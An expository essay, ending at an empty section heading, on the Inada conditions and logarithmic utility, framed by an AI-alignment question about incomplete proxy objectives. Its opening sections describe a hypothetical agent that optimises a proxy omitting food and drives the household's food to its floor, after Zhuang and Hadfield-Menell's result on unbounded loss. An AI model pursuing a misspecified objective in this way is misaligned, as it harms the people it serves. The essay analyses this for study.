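# Inada conditions and utility that falls without bound as an attribute nears zero

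## What do the Inada conditions say, and how do they bear on an incomplete proxy?

The Inada conditions are assumptions about the shape of a function that turns a quantity of something into a result, such as capital into output or bread into satisfaction. Under these conditions, more of the quantity always helps, each extra unit helps less than the one before, and the value of a little more grows without limit as the quantity approaches zero. They are named after Ken-Ichi Inada, a Japanese economist who made them explicit for production functions in 1963. Economists later applied them to utility, a numerical score for how well off a person is.

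The conditions are relevant to a worry about optimisers, which are agents, human or machine, that push an objective as high as they can. Nobody manages to write down everything they care about. If human values have the shape that growth economists often assume, and in particular a logarithmic one, then the harm from leaving one item out of the objective might have no limit. A household budget shows how.

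### A household and its agent

A household has ten units of money to spend each week and cares about two things, food and leisure (outings, films, a day at the sea). One unit of money buys one unit of either. Food and leisure are *attributes*: measurable aspects of the world that a person values, more of each being better. *True utility* is the function that scores states of the world by everything the person values. For this household let it be

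U = ln(food) + ln(leisure),

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Marginal utility* is the extra utility from a little more of one attribute, in other words the slope of the utility function. With nine units of food and one of leisure, the marginal utility of food is 1/9 and that of leisure is 1, so the household would much rather have a little more leisure than a little more food.

The *feasible set* contains the states that resources and physical floors allow. A *physical floor*, written b, is the lowest level that an attribute can reach in the world. For example, if the grocer delivers a standing order worth 0.1 units, paid from the ten, and nobody can cancel it, the floor for food is 0.1. Without the order, the floor would be zero, since the amount of food can't be negative.

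An agent with the whole of U as its objective would spend five units each on food and leisure, for a true utility of about 3.22. But the household tells its agent only about leisure. That objective is an *incomplete proxy* because it rewards only some of the attributes the household values. Food is the *omitted attribute*. The agent spends 9.9 units on leisure and leaves the household with 0.1 units of food, so true utility drops to about −0.01. The *loss*, which is true utility at the best feasible state minus true utility at the state the proxy leads to, is 3.23. The agent cuts food only because the money can buy outings instead.

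*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with the older case of King Midas. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his wish also left out food.

### The conditions

A *production function* relates what goes into making something to what comes out, for instance hours of digging in the household's vegetable plot to kilograms of potatoes. Its slope is the marginal product, the extra output from a little more of one input. Growth economists use such functions for whole economies, with capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L as the inputs. If doubling both inputs doubles output, a property that economists call constant returns to scale, one can divide everything by the amount of labour and write output per worker as f(k), where k is capital per worker. Greiner, in the encyclopedia entry *Inada Conditions*, lists five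 conditions on f:

1. f(0) = 0. Without capital there is no output.
2. f′(k) > 0. More capital always means more output.
3. f″(k) < 0. The slope falls as capital grows, so the curve is strictly concave.
4. f′(k) → ∞ as k → 0. The slope grows without limit as capital shrinks to nothing.
5. f′(k) → 0 as k → ∞. With enough capital, a little more adds next to nothing.

The fourth condition is the *Inada condition at zero*. The square root, f(k) = √k, satisfies all five conditions. Its slope is 50 at k = 0.0001, 5 at k = 0.01, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.005 at k = 10,000.

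The list of conditions varies slightly between authors. De la Fonteijne (2015), in *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, adds that output must grow without limit as capital does. Färe and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, state the limits for capital and labour separately, and each limit must hold for every positive amount of the other input. The marginal product of capital must therefore grow without bound as capital nears zero, even when there are very few workers.

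The fourth condition is close to calling an input indispensable, but an indispensable input can still have a finite marginal value at zero. Irmen and Maußner (2014), in *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output*, call an input essential if output vanishes without it, whatever the amount of the other input. They prove that, given constant returns and positive but diminishing marginal products, the limits at zero and infinity hold for both inputs exactly when both are essential and output grows without bound as either input does. Essentiality alone does not guarantee those limits. In their counterexample, F(K, L) = L(1 − e^(−βK/L)) with β a positive constant, there is no output without capital, yet the marginal product of capital at zero is β, which is finite.

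When authors apply the Inada conditions to utility, they tend to drop f(0) = 0. Output has a natural zero, but the zero of a utility scale is conventional, so the condition has no obvious counterpart. The rest carries over because diminishing marginal product plays the same role in production theory as diminishing marginal utility does in consumer theory, although the two ideas are distinct (HET Website, *The Production Function*). Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, explain the utility version with bread. More bread brings more utility, but each new piece adds less than the last. In the limit of infinite bread, another piece adds nothing, and as bread runs out, its marginal utility goes to infinity. *On a Non-Standard Stochastic Control Problem* (2008) gives the same limits for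 a utility function on the positive numbers, and *Existence of an endogenously complete equilibrium driven by a diffusion* (2013) gives them for one whose domain includes zero. None of the three papers requires f(0) = 0, which allows the use of the logarithm, which has no finite value at zero.

Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, put a limit condition on utility "instead of introducing a subsistence minimum". He wanted a strong incentive to avoid periods of very low consumption, and steep utility near zero can provide one without anyone having to specify how much consumption is enough.

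### The logarithm near zero

The graph of ln x crosses the horizontal axis at x = 1. To the right it rises ever more slowly, reaching only 2.30 at x = 10 and 4.61 at x = 100. To the left it falls ever more steeply, to −2.30 at x = 0.1 and −6.91 at x = 0.001, and approaches the vertical axis without touching it. Dividing x by 10 always lowers ln x by about 2.30, and one can divide a positive number by 10 as often as one likes, so ln x eventually falls below any number one can name. Mathematicians call such a function *unbounded below*.

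The square root makes a useful comparison, because its slope also goes to infinity at zero.

| x | ln x | slope of ln x | √x | slope of √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 10 | 0.316 | 1.58 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 15.8 |
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 500 |

As the attribute nears zero, the slopes of the logarithm and the square root both grow without limit. The logarithm's value also falls without limit, but the square root's falls only to 0, because its curve steepens over so short a stretch that the total drop is finite. An infinite slope at zero therefore doesn't guarantee that utility falls without bound. A simple test of how fast marginal utility grows distinguishes the two cases.

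The Inada conditions require utility to have an infinite slope at zero, but its value there can be finite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conflate the two when they write that CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) utility pushes low values towards minus infinity, as the Inada conditions require. CRRA utility has marginal utility x^(−γ), where γ measures curvature and γ = 1 gives the logarithm. With γ = ½, their formula becomes 2(√x − 1), which has an infinite slope at zero but a value there of −2. The error does not affect their experiment, in which they train a small language model on separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformation they apply to the harmlessness score is logarithmic above a threshold and linear with slope 2 below it, so its slope never exceeds 2.

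### The argument in four steps

The argument that an incomplete proxy can cause unlimited loss has four steps, and each needs an assumption of its own.

1. *The proxy omits an attribute.* This assumes that the person values something which the objective does not mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat that as the normal case, because engineering and cognitive limits make a full list of what people care about intractable.

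2. *Optimisation pushes the omitted attribute to its floor.* While the household still has more food than the standing order, the agent can move a coin from food to leisure and score higher, so it stops only at the floor. This assumes that both attributes draw on the same resources, that the proxy keeps rising with leisure, and that the agent optimises all the way. A household with a locked grocery account would keep its meals. So, perhaps, would one whose agent was content with six units of leisure.

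3. *True utility has no lower bound near that floor.* The assumption here is partly about values and partly about the world. Utility must fall without bound as the attribute nears some level, and the floor must lie at that level or as close to it as one likes. The logarithm meets the first demand at zero. A standing order of 0.1 units breaks the second.

4. *So the loss has no limit.* For this to follow, gains in the attributes that the proxy does mention must not make up for the fall. In the household they cannot: leisure can at most double, from five units to ten, which adds 0.69 to true utility, whereas the logarithm of food has no bottom. If the standing order shrinks to 0.001 units, the loss rises from 3.23 to 7.82, and for any loss one cares to name there is a floor low enough to exceed it.

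For any fixed floor above zero, the loss is finite and often modest, but it grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem of this kind for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes and omits at least one, under a condition on which states are both feasible and good. They do not mention Inada, and their utility functions need not be steep anywhere. In their example of a system that recommends content, utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so each attribute has a marginal utility of 1 at every level. Losses in their theorem can be unlimited because it lets attributes fall far below zero. For an attribute that cannot go below zero, such as food, an unlimited loss has to come from utility that falls without bound as the attribute nears zero, as logarithmic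 utility does.

The Inada condition at zero does not guarantee step 3. If the household's utility were √food + √leisure and everything else stayed the same, the marginal utility of food would still go to infinity as food ran out, and five and five would still be the best split. The agent that knows only about leisure would still cut food to its floor. But even with no standing order and no food, true utility would fall only from 4.47 to 3.16, so the loss never exceeds 1.31, however low the floor.

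The infinite slope does ensure that an agent with a complete objective always buys some food, because when it has none, the first crumb adds more utility per coin than any outing. This is part of the conditions' appeal in growth theory, where, as Irmen and Maußner note, they are in many circumstances enough to guarantee an interior equilibrium, one in which no quantity is zero. The guarantee does not extend to an attribute that the objective omits. True utility still rises steeply with the first crumb, but the agent is maximising a proxy that leaves out food, so the proxy's slope with respect to food is zero.

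## Where did the Inada conditions come from, and were they assumed for convenience?

The Inada conditions grew out of the question of whether an economy that saves a fixed share of its income while its workforce keeps growing will settle into steady growth, or instead collapse or explode. In Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's model, steady growth happened only by coincidence. The model assumed that a unit of output takes fixed amounts of capital and labour, so if ten farm workers have nine spades, one worker is idle. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow described the result as a knife-edge, because if the saving rate or the growth of the labour force slips slightly from one exact value, the economy gets growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. He blamed the fixed proportions and replaced them with a production function in which capital and labour can substitute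 for each other.

Solow opened the paper by writing that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true" and that the skill lies in choosing simplifications to which the results are not very sensitive. If a result does depend sensitively on an assumption, he called that assumption crucial and wanted it to be reasonably realistic. He thought the assumption of fixed proportions failed this test. The Inada conditions, which later guaranteed his own result, should be judged by the same standard.

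### Capital per worker in Solow's model

As before, k is capital per worker and f(k) is output per worker. People save a share s of output, the labour force grows at the rate n, and a share d of the capital wears out each year. Saving supplies s f(k) of new capital per worker. Of this, (n + d)k goes on equipping new workers and replacing worn-out machines, and the rest raises capital per worker:

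change in k = s f(k) − (n + d)k.

Capital per worker holds steady when s f(k) = (n + d)k. Solow measured output net of depreciation, so his equation has n in place of n + d.

If f(k) = k^(1/3), s = 0.2 and n + d = 0.1, saving equals the amount needed to maintain capital per worker when k^(2/3) = 2, which gives a steady level k* of 2.83. At k = 1 the economy saves 0.2 and needs only 0.1, so capital per worker rises. At k = 8 it saves 0.4 and needs 0.8, so capital per worker falls. Even if people save only 4 percent of output, there is a steady state at k* = 0.25, though a poor one. The slope of k^(1/3) grows without limit near zero, so for any positive saving rate there is a stock of capital small enough that saving more than maintains it.

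Let f(k) = 2k/(1 + k). This curve also starts at the origin, rises and flattens out, but its slope at zero is only 2. With s = 0.2, the steady level is 3, hardly different from before. With s = 0.04, the economy saves 0.08k/(1 + k), which is less than 0.1k at every positive k. Capital per worker then falls towards zero from any starting point, eventually at about 2 percent a year.

The linear function f(k) = Ak, where A is a constant, has no diminishing returns. Capital per worker grows at the rate sA − (n + d) whatever its level. If s = 0.2 and n + d = 0.1, it grows by 2 percent a year forever when A = 0.6 and shrinks by 2 percent a year when A = 0.4. It stays constant only when A is exactly 0.5, so the knife-edge returns.

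Dividing the steady-state equation by k gives f(k)/k = (n + d)/s. If f is strictly concave and f(0) = 0, then output per unit of capital, f(k)/k, falls continuously from the slope of f at zero to the slope of f at infinity as k grows. It therefore equals (n + d)/s exactly once if that number lies between the two slopes, and otherwise never. When the slope at zero is infinite and the slope at infinity is zero, every positive number lies between them. Greiner's entry *Inada Conditions* states that a unique positive k* then exists and that the economy returns to it from either side.

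The Inada limits thus guarantee a steady state for every saving rate and every rate of population growth. Weaker conditions are enough for any particular economy. If s = 0.2 and n + d = 0.1, it is enough for the slope to be above 0.5 at zero and below 0.5 at infinity. If s is 0.04 instead, the threshold rises to 2.5, and 2k/(1 + k) does not meet it because its slope at zero is only 2.

Solow wrote that the steady adjustment comes about "because of the way I have drawn the productivity curve", and he drew other curves that give different results. One crosses the line nk three times, so two economies with the same technology and saving rate can settle at different incomes because one began with more capital. He also gave two curves with diminishing marginal product and no steady state. The curve s f(k) = nk + √k is infinitely steep at zero, but its slope always stays above n, so income per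 head grows without limit. The curve s f(k) = nk/(k + 1) has slope n at zero and lies below the line nk for all positive k, so income per head falls for ever. Solow noted that total income still rises in that economy, because net investment stays positive and the labour force grows.

One of his worked examples shows that the condition at zero does not by itself guarantee a steady state. In the function (a√k + 1)², where a is a positive constant, the marginal product of capital is infinite at zero and falls towards a² rather than zero. If sa² exceeds n, the economy never reaches a steady state. The table compares this example with the earlier ones, using n + d = 0.1 throughout.

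| f(k) | slope at zero | slope at infinity | s | what happens to k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k^(1/3) | infinite | 0 | 0.2 | settles at 2.83 |
| k^(1/3) | infinite | 0 | 0.04 | settles at 0.25 |
| 2k/(1 + k) | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | settles at 3 |
| 2k/(1 + k) | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | falls to zero |
| (0.5√k + 1)² | infinite | 0.25 | 0.2 | settles at 23.3 |
| (√k + 1)² | infinite | 1 | 0.2 | grows for ever |
| 0.6k | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | grows for ever |

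Solow used the argument that the Inada conditions later made general, but only for the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is K^a L^(1−a) with a between 0 and 1. He observed that the marginal product of capital rises indefinitely as capital per worker falls. The saving curve must therefore start out above the line nk, and because a is less than 1, it must later cross that line. In 1956 the infinite slope was a known property of a favourite example, and nobody had yet made it an assumption about production in general.

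### Uzawa's two sectors and Inada's comment

The economy in Solow's model makes a single good, which people either consume or install as machinery. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa split production into one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes capital goods. According to HET Website's *The Uzawa Two-Sector*, James Meade and Mordecai Kurz made similar extensions, and a surge of research followed in the 1960s, most of it in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

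In Uzawa's first version, as HET Website's *Two-Sector Growth* sets it out, workers consume all their wages and capitalists save all their profits. A few lines of algebra show why the limits at zero and infinity matter there. Spending on new machines equals total profit, which is the number of machines times the rent that each one earns. Competition makes that rent equal to the price of a machine times the marginal product of capital in the sector that builds machines. Dividing by the price of a machine leaves

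new machines = existing machines × g′(k),

where g is output per worker in the machine-building sector and k is capital per worker in that sector alone. The stock of machines then grows at the rate g′(k) − d, and it keeps pace with the labour force when g′(k) = n + d. If the slope of g runs all the way from infinity down to zero, some k satisfies this equation for any n + d one likes. With g(k) = k^(1/3) and n + d = 0.1, it is 6.09.

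A two-sector economy also has a difficulty that Solow's lacks, because both sectors face the same wage and the same rent on machines, and each needs a capital stock per worker, k, that minimizes its costs at those prices. For a sector with production function f, costs are lowest when the ratio of wage to rent equals (f − kf′)/f′. If this expression takes every positive value as k varies, each sector has a cost-minimizing capital stock at any positive prices. This holds whenever f(0) = 0 and the slope of f falls to zero as k goes to infinity. The slope at zero doesn't have to be infinite. For example, 2k/(1 + k) has a slope of 2 at zero, and the expression equals k², which takes every positive value. Economists usually assume the Inada conditions together, but each has a separate role.

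Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Färe and Primont attribute the properties to Inada. De la Fonteijne writes that Uzawa proved certain conditions sufficient for equilibria to exist in his two-sector model, and that Inada noticed those conditions and made them more explicit. The publication record fits de la Fonteijne's version better, because Inada was commenting on Uzawa's model. His article, *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth: Comments and a Generalization*, directly follows Uzawa's *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth II* in a 1963 issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. Most likely, Solow knew what the limits do, Uzawa relied on them, and Inada stated them as general conditions, which is probably why they carry his name.

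Some participants were uneasy about how much these models assumed. Uzawa's economy is always stable if making consumer goods takes more capital per worker than making machines does. Solow, whom de la Fonteijne quotes, found it paradoxical that stability should depend on "such a casual property of the technology". When Frank Hahn wrote in 1965 of "terrible assumptions", he meant those that make the equilibrium at any one moment unique, not the Inada conditions. He set these apart from "the rest of the story", which is to ensure a steady state with positive wages and rents. The limits at zero and infinity mainly serve that second purpose.

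### From production to utility

At first the conditions concerned only production. Economists extended them to utility when they began to ask how much a country ought to save. Uzawa (1963) opens *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* with that problem, which he calls basic to economic planning, particularly in underdeveloped countries. David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans published the best-known answers in 1965. Spear and Young, in *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, trace Koopmans's paper to a study week at the Vatican in October 1963 on the use of econometric analysis in development plans. Solow had fixed the saving rate, but in the Cass and Koopmans models a planner chooses the path of consumption and needs a utility function to compare paths.

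A planner who can choose any path can also choose zero consumption for a while, which makes the mathematics awkward. Suppose a household has one sack of grain for two years, and mice eat four fifths of whatever it stores. Its utility each year is ln(1 + c), where c is the grain it eats. If it eats the whole sack this year, its marginal utility this year is 0.5. Storing a little grain would add only 0.2 per unit stored, because a fifth survives to next year, when marginal utility is 1. The household therefore stores nothing, and its best choice satisfies an inequality, 0.5 > 0.2, instead of an equation between the two marginal values.

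With ln c in place of ln(1 + c), the first grain eaten next year has an infinite marginal utility, so the household stores something however many mice there are. It stores half the sack and eats a tenth of a sack next year. Marginal utility this year is then 2, and so is next year's marginal utility multiplied by the fifth that survives. This equation is called a first-order condition. A growth model has one for every pair of neighbouring dates, and if all of them hold as equalities, one can use them to work from the first date to the last. The Inada condition at zero is convenient because without it one must also ask at each date whether consumption is zero, which over thirty dates gives, in principle, more than a billion patterns to rule out.

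Koopmans nevertheless had another reason for his limit condition, which he used in place of a subsistence minimum, and he assumed more than an infinite slope. His paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* defines utility only for consumption above zero. Later, when he discounts future utility, he has to stipulate that consumption stays clear of very low levels because, he explains, total utility could otherwise diverge to minus infinity under the limit condition. That could not happen if utility had a lower bound. For instance, if utility never fell below −10 a year, the total over all future time at a discount rate of 5 percent could not fall below −200. So Koopmans did assume that utility itself goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. For any concave function, this implies an infinite slope, because a curve with a bounded slope can fall only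 a finite distance between consumption of 1 and consumption of 0.

Koopmans assumed the limit at zero to keep every period out of extreme want, which was a judgement about what a plan should avoid. He explained the concavity of utility in similar terms, as giving more weight to an extra unit of consumption for a poor generation than for a rich one. Elsewhere in the paper he added up utility over time for "mathematical simplicity", although this was somewhat less realistic, but he did not give convenience as a reason for the limit at zero.

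Koopmans was choosing a rule for ranking development plans, not presenting a finding about people. In his model, the planner maximises a function that falls to minus infinity at zero consumption, which deters plans that let consumption fall that far. Even an economy that starts with very little capital can keep consumption above zero while it grows, so no sensible plan brings it near zero.

Later presentations of the Cass-Koopmans model usually assume only that marginal utility is infinite at zero, which is enough to keep consumption positive in problems like the household's. This weaker assumption only partly preserves Koopmans's ethical reason. A planner whose utility is √c will always leave some consumption for every period, but would treat near-starvation in one period as a finite loss that enough consumption in other periods can outweigh.

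### What the conditions claim about the world

Growth textbooks are fairly open about why they assume the conditions. In *Advanced Macroeconomics*, David Romer says their role is to keep the path of the economy from diverging, and concedes that they are stronger than the central results need. In *Introduction to Modern Economic Growth*, Daron Acemoglu stresses that they ensure interior equilibria. Both reasons concern how the model behaves rather than evidence about real production. De la Fonteijne says more directly that the conditions are useful because they allow one simple statement for all saving rates and parameters. He considers it a weakness that they exclude most commonly used production functions, many of which have the same steady state within a certain range anyway.

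In Solow's model, an observation can replace the condition at zero. Suppose we see capital per worker rise at some level k₀ under a constant saving rate. Then s f(k₀)/k₀ exceeds n + d. Because f is concave and f(0) is not negative, output per unit of capital is at least as high at every level below k₀, so capital per worker would rise from there too. It therefore can't collapse to zero, even if the slope of f at zero is finite. By Solow's standard, the condition isn't crucial here, so its lack of realism does little harm.

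With constant returns to scale and no output without capital, the slope at zero is also the most that one unit of capital can ever yield, however many workers use it. An infinite slope therefore means that one spade could dig a field of any size, given enough workers. If output is K^(1/3)L^(2/3), a thousand workers sharing one spade produce 100 units and a million produce 10,000. If output is 2KL/(K + L), which is the function 2k/(1 + k) written out for the whole economy, one spade never yields more than 2 units, because the slope at zero is 2.

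Färe and Primont show that the Inada conditions can conflict with the law of diminishing returns as Ronald Shephard formulated it in 1970. Under Shephard's law, an input is essential to production if and only if a fixed amount of it limits output, however much of the other input one adds. His proof assumes that, for any given output, there is a limit to how much of each input can be used without waste, which he took to be an obvious physical fact. Färe and Primont prove that under his assumptions the Inada condition at zero for capital cannot hold if capital is essential, because the condition implies that a given stock of capital can produce unlimited output with enough labour. The Cobb-Douglas function violates Shephard's assumption about waste. If output is √(KL), a thousand units of capital and a thousandth of a unit of labour make one unit of output without waste, as do a million and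 a millionth.

Färe and Primont conclude that one must choose between the two approaches, and they leave open whether growth theory could keep its central results under Shephard's law. At least one result, a stable steady state, can survive without the infinite slope if people save enough. Färe had earlier shown that the law follows from a weaker assumption: if efficient production can use arbitrarily little of an input, it can also use none. The function 2KL/(K + L) meets this requirement because making one unit of output always takes more than half a unit of each input. With n + d = 0.1, this function has a stable steady state whenever people save more than 5 percent of their income.

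Irmen and Maussner (2017), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*, derive the Inada conditions from two properties that are easier to picture. The first, that both inputs are essential, sounds like common sense. The second is that output grows without bound as either input does, even if the other is fixed. This is harder to believe, because it implies that enough diggers sharing one spade could dig a hole of any size.

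The objection is stronger for raw materials, since it rests on a law of physics. If every loaf must contain 500 grams of flour, a gram of flour can never make more than 1/500 of a loaf, so the marginal product of even the first gram can't exceed that. Stefan Baumgärtner argued in *The Inada Conditions for Material Resource Inputs Reconsidered* (2004) that the conservation of mass bounds the marginal product of any material resource, so the Inada condition at zero cannot hold for it. The argument covers inputs that end up inside the product, so it doesn't apply to labour. It also has no counterpart for utility, because no law of nature limits how much relief a starving person can get from a slice of bread.

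Economists also dispute what the Inada conditions imply about the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the rent on capital. For the Cobb-Douglas function, it is always 1. Barelli and Pessoa argued in 2003 that any production function satisfying the Inada conditions must behave like a Cobb-Douglas function at very low and very high capital per worker. Litina and Palivos corrected them in 2008, showing that the conditions imply only that the elasticity tends to 1. De la Fonteijne defends the original claim but admits that his proof could be more precise.

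The correction is sound as far as it goes. For k close to zero, the function 1/ln(1/k) is concave, vanishes at zero and has an infinite slope there, and its elasticity tends to 1. Yet the share of output that goes to capital shrinks to nothing, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas function it is a positive constant. De la Fonteijne's proof goes wrong where he takes it that capital's share must eventually move in one direction only. Take

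f(k) = √k · e^(−0.1 cos(ln k)).

This function satisfies all the Inada conditions, but as k nears zero, capital's share keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 and the elasticity between 0.71 and 1.67. So even the corrected claim needs the extra premise that the elasticity settles down. If it does, it must settle at 1. An economist who uses a production function with a constant elasticity, as many do, can therefore have the full Inada conditions only by choosing Cobb-Douglas, which fixes how easily machines replace workers at every level of capital.

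The condition at zero matters most when output is random. Takashi Kamihigashi, in *Almost Sure Convergence to Zero in Stochastic Growth Models* (2006), showed that if the production function lacks the infinite slope at zero and the shocks to output are volatile enough, every feasible path of the economy goes to zero with probability one. For example, suppose a farmer replants the whole harvest every year. The harvest is at most 1.1 times the seed in average weather, and each year's weather multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.4 with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1, so expected growth can be as high as 10 percent a year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the seed by at most 1.1 × 1.6 × 1.1 × 0.4, or about 0.77. Over many years good and bad weather occur about equally often, so the stock of seed shrinks toward zero even though the farmer never eats any of it.

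If the harvest in average weather were the cube root of the seed, the farmer would be safe. A stock of one millionth would yield one hundredth, ten thousand times as much, and a smaller stock would grow by an even larger multiple. In Kamihigashi's setting, the infinite slope determines whether the stock survives or goes extinct, so by Solow's standard it is a crucial assumption and has to be realistic. It isn't realistic for seed, because a single grain can produce only a limited number of others.

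For production functions, the Inada conditions were largely assumed for convenience. The condition at zero mostly saves theorists from having to state an inequality that growing economies satisfy anyway. Where a result does depend on the condition, as it does under heavy risk, the physical evidence tends to count against it. In utility theory, economists assume the same limit partly to keep consumption positive and partly, in Koopmans's case, as a moral rule against plans that let people come close to starving. Neither use required anyone to examine how people value things that have almost run out. The assumption's use in growth economics is therefore weak evidence that human values have this shape, and an argument that infers unlimited loss from an omitted attribute needs other support.

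## Where does logarithmic utility come from, and why is it so common in growth models?

Logarithmic utility is more than two centuries older than the Inada conditions and came from a question about gambling. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know what a risky prospect is worth to the person who holds it. The accepted answer was its average payout. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of his 1738 Latin paper, challenges this answer with the example of a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that pays twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The average payout is ten thousand ducats, but the man could reasonably sell the ticket for nine thousand, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that one should instead average the utility of the payouts, which depends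 on how much the person already owns.

### Bernoulli's premise

To calculate with utility, Bernoulli needed to know its shape. He thought it "highly probable" that a small gain always brings utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. One more ducat then does half as much for someone with 200 ducats as for someone with 100. If x is wealth, dx a small gain and dy the utility it adds, the premise is

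dy = b dx/x,

where b is a positive constant. Adding up the small gains from a starting wealth a to a wealth x gives y = b ln(x/a). Every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, 0.69b. Like any logarithm, this function is unbounded below, and Bernoulli identified the vertical line at zero wealth as its asymptote.

Bernoulli supported the premise by comparing two men. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats that yields 5,000 ducats a year, and the other has 100,000 half-ducats that yield 5,000 half-ducats a year. He thought a ducat clearly means as much to the first man as a half-ducat does to the second. This assumes that needs and plans grow in proportion to wealth, which is plausible for two rich men. It is less plausible for a man with 100 ducats and a man with a tenth of a ducat, because bread costs them the same. Bernoulli admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs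 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, but he considered them extremely rare.

Bernoulli considered what happens at zero wealth. His definition of wealth includes food, clothing and the ability to earn, so nobody owns nothing "unless he starves to death". A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty on condition that he never beg or work again. If he would accept no less than a hundred, Bernoulli counts him as owning a hundred.

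Bernoulli also concluded from the shape of the curve near zero that a man who risks everything "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain". A person with logarithmic utility and a fortune A should stake at most AG/(A + G) on an even chance of winning G. Someone with 100 ducats should stake up to 50 to win 100, up to 90 to win 900 and up to 99 to win 9,900, but never the full 100.

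The puzzle that prompted his work doesn't require anything so drastic. His cousin Nicolas Bernoulli had described a game in which Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. Peter pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and keeps doubling the payment for each later toss. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the average payout, so the average is infinite, but no sensible person would pay even twenty ducats to take Paul's place. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

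Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had already solved the puzzle in 1728. In one of his two solutions, satisfaction grows with the square root of the winnings, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. The logarithm and the square root both solve the puzzle by flattening out at large sums, so the coin game gives no reason to prefer the logarithm. The two differ near zero, where only the logarithm falls without bound. A person with 100 ducats whose utility is the square root of wealth would stake all of it on an even chance of winning anything above 300. Bernoulli's case for the logarithm rests on the premise of inverse proportion, which he extended to very small fortunes without testing it.

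### A planner who saves a constant share

Growth economists use the logarithm for a different reason. It lets them solve some models by hand, which is possible for few models with random output. Spear and Young, in *Generalizations of optimal growth theory*, quote James Mirrlees, who tried in 1964 to work out how much a planner should save when output is uncertain and found it "remarkably difficult to get any results". Brock and Mirman supplied a general theory in *Optimal economic growth and uncertainty* (1972). The example that economists associate with them, set out in *The Brock-Mirman Stochastic Growth Model*, combines logarithmic utility with a Cobb-Douglas production function and capital that wears out completely in one period.

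Grain makes a good picture of such an economy. This year's harvest is y₀. People eat c₀ and plant the rest, k₁, which is all used up in growing next year's harvest, k₁^a, with a between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies each year's utility by a factor β, slightly below 1, for every year that it lies in the future. Eating slightly less this year costs 1/c₀ of utility per unit of grain. Planting that grain instead yields a k₁^(a−1) units next year, each worth 1/c₁. At the best plan the two sides balance:

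1/c₀ = β · a k₁^(a−1) / c₁.

Now guess that the planner saves the same share s of every harvest. Then c₀ = (1 − s)y₀ and c₁ = (1 − s)k₁^a, and the equation becomes

1/((1 − s)y₀) = βa/((1 − s)k₁).

The factor 1 − s cancels, leaving k₁ = aβy₀, so the guess was right and s = aβ. For a = 0.3 and β = 0.95, the planner saves 28.5 percent of every harvest. No other plan does better, because the problem is concave and the discounted value of the planted grain approaches zero over time.

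Random weather doesn't change this rule. If good weather doubles next year's harvest, it doubles the return on planting, but it also doubles next year's consumption and so halves the marginal utility of grain. The two effects cancel, so the planner saves 28.5 percent whatever the forecast. For the same reason, the household with the sack of grain stores half of it whether or not mice will eat some of what it stores. With steady weather, an economy that starts poor, planting only 0.01 units, plants 0.072 the next year, then 0.129 and 0.154, and eventually settles at 0.166.

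For CRRA utility with marginal utility c^(−γ), the guess of a constant share works only when γ = 1. With any other γ, the two sides of the balancing equation contain different powers of the harvest, so no single share can satisfy it for every harvest. The planner then needs a whole function that gives the best share for each level of capital, and in general economists have to compute it numerically. They can guess a function and improve it until it stops changing, or they can start near the steady state and trace the best path backwards. The second method, with a = 0.3, β = 0.95 and steady weather, gives these shares:

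| capital, relative to its steady level | share saved, γ = ½ | share saved, γ = 1 | share saved, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fortieth | 41% | 28.5% | 18% |
| one fifth | 34% | 28.5% | 23% |
| equal | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

A planner with γ = 2 is less willing to let people go hungry now for a richer future, and so saves less while the economy is poor. At the steady level, all three planners behave alike. Consumption there is the same every year, so its marginal utility cancels from the balancing equation and γ drops out.

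McCallum (1988), in *Real Business Cycle Models*, writes that very few functional forms allow an explicit solution. He calls the logarithm with a Cobb-Douglas function a "reasonably attractive combination" that does, and says this is why several papers feature it. His version adds a logarithm of leisure, and in it people work the same number of hours in good times and bad. The model also predicts that consumption and investment fluctuate equally. He counts both results as faults because American data contradict them. Letting capital last longer than one period corrects them, but then the model has no explicit solution, even with logarithmic utility. Economists who want longer-lived capital have to approximate and simulate anyway, as Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott did in an influential 1982 model, so easier algebra can't be the whole reason the logarithm stayed popular.

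### Constant hours and steady growth

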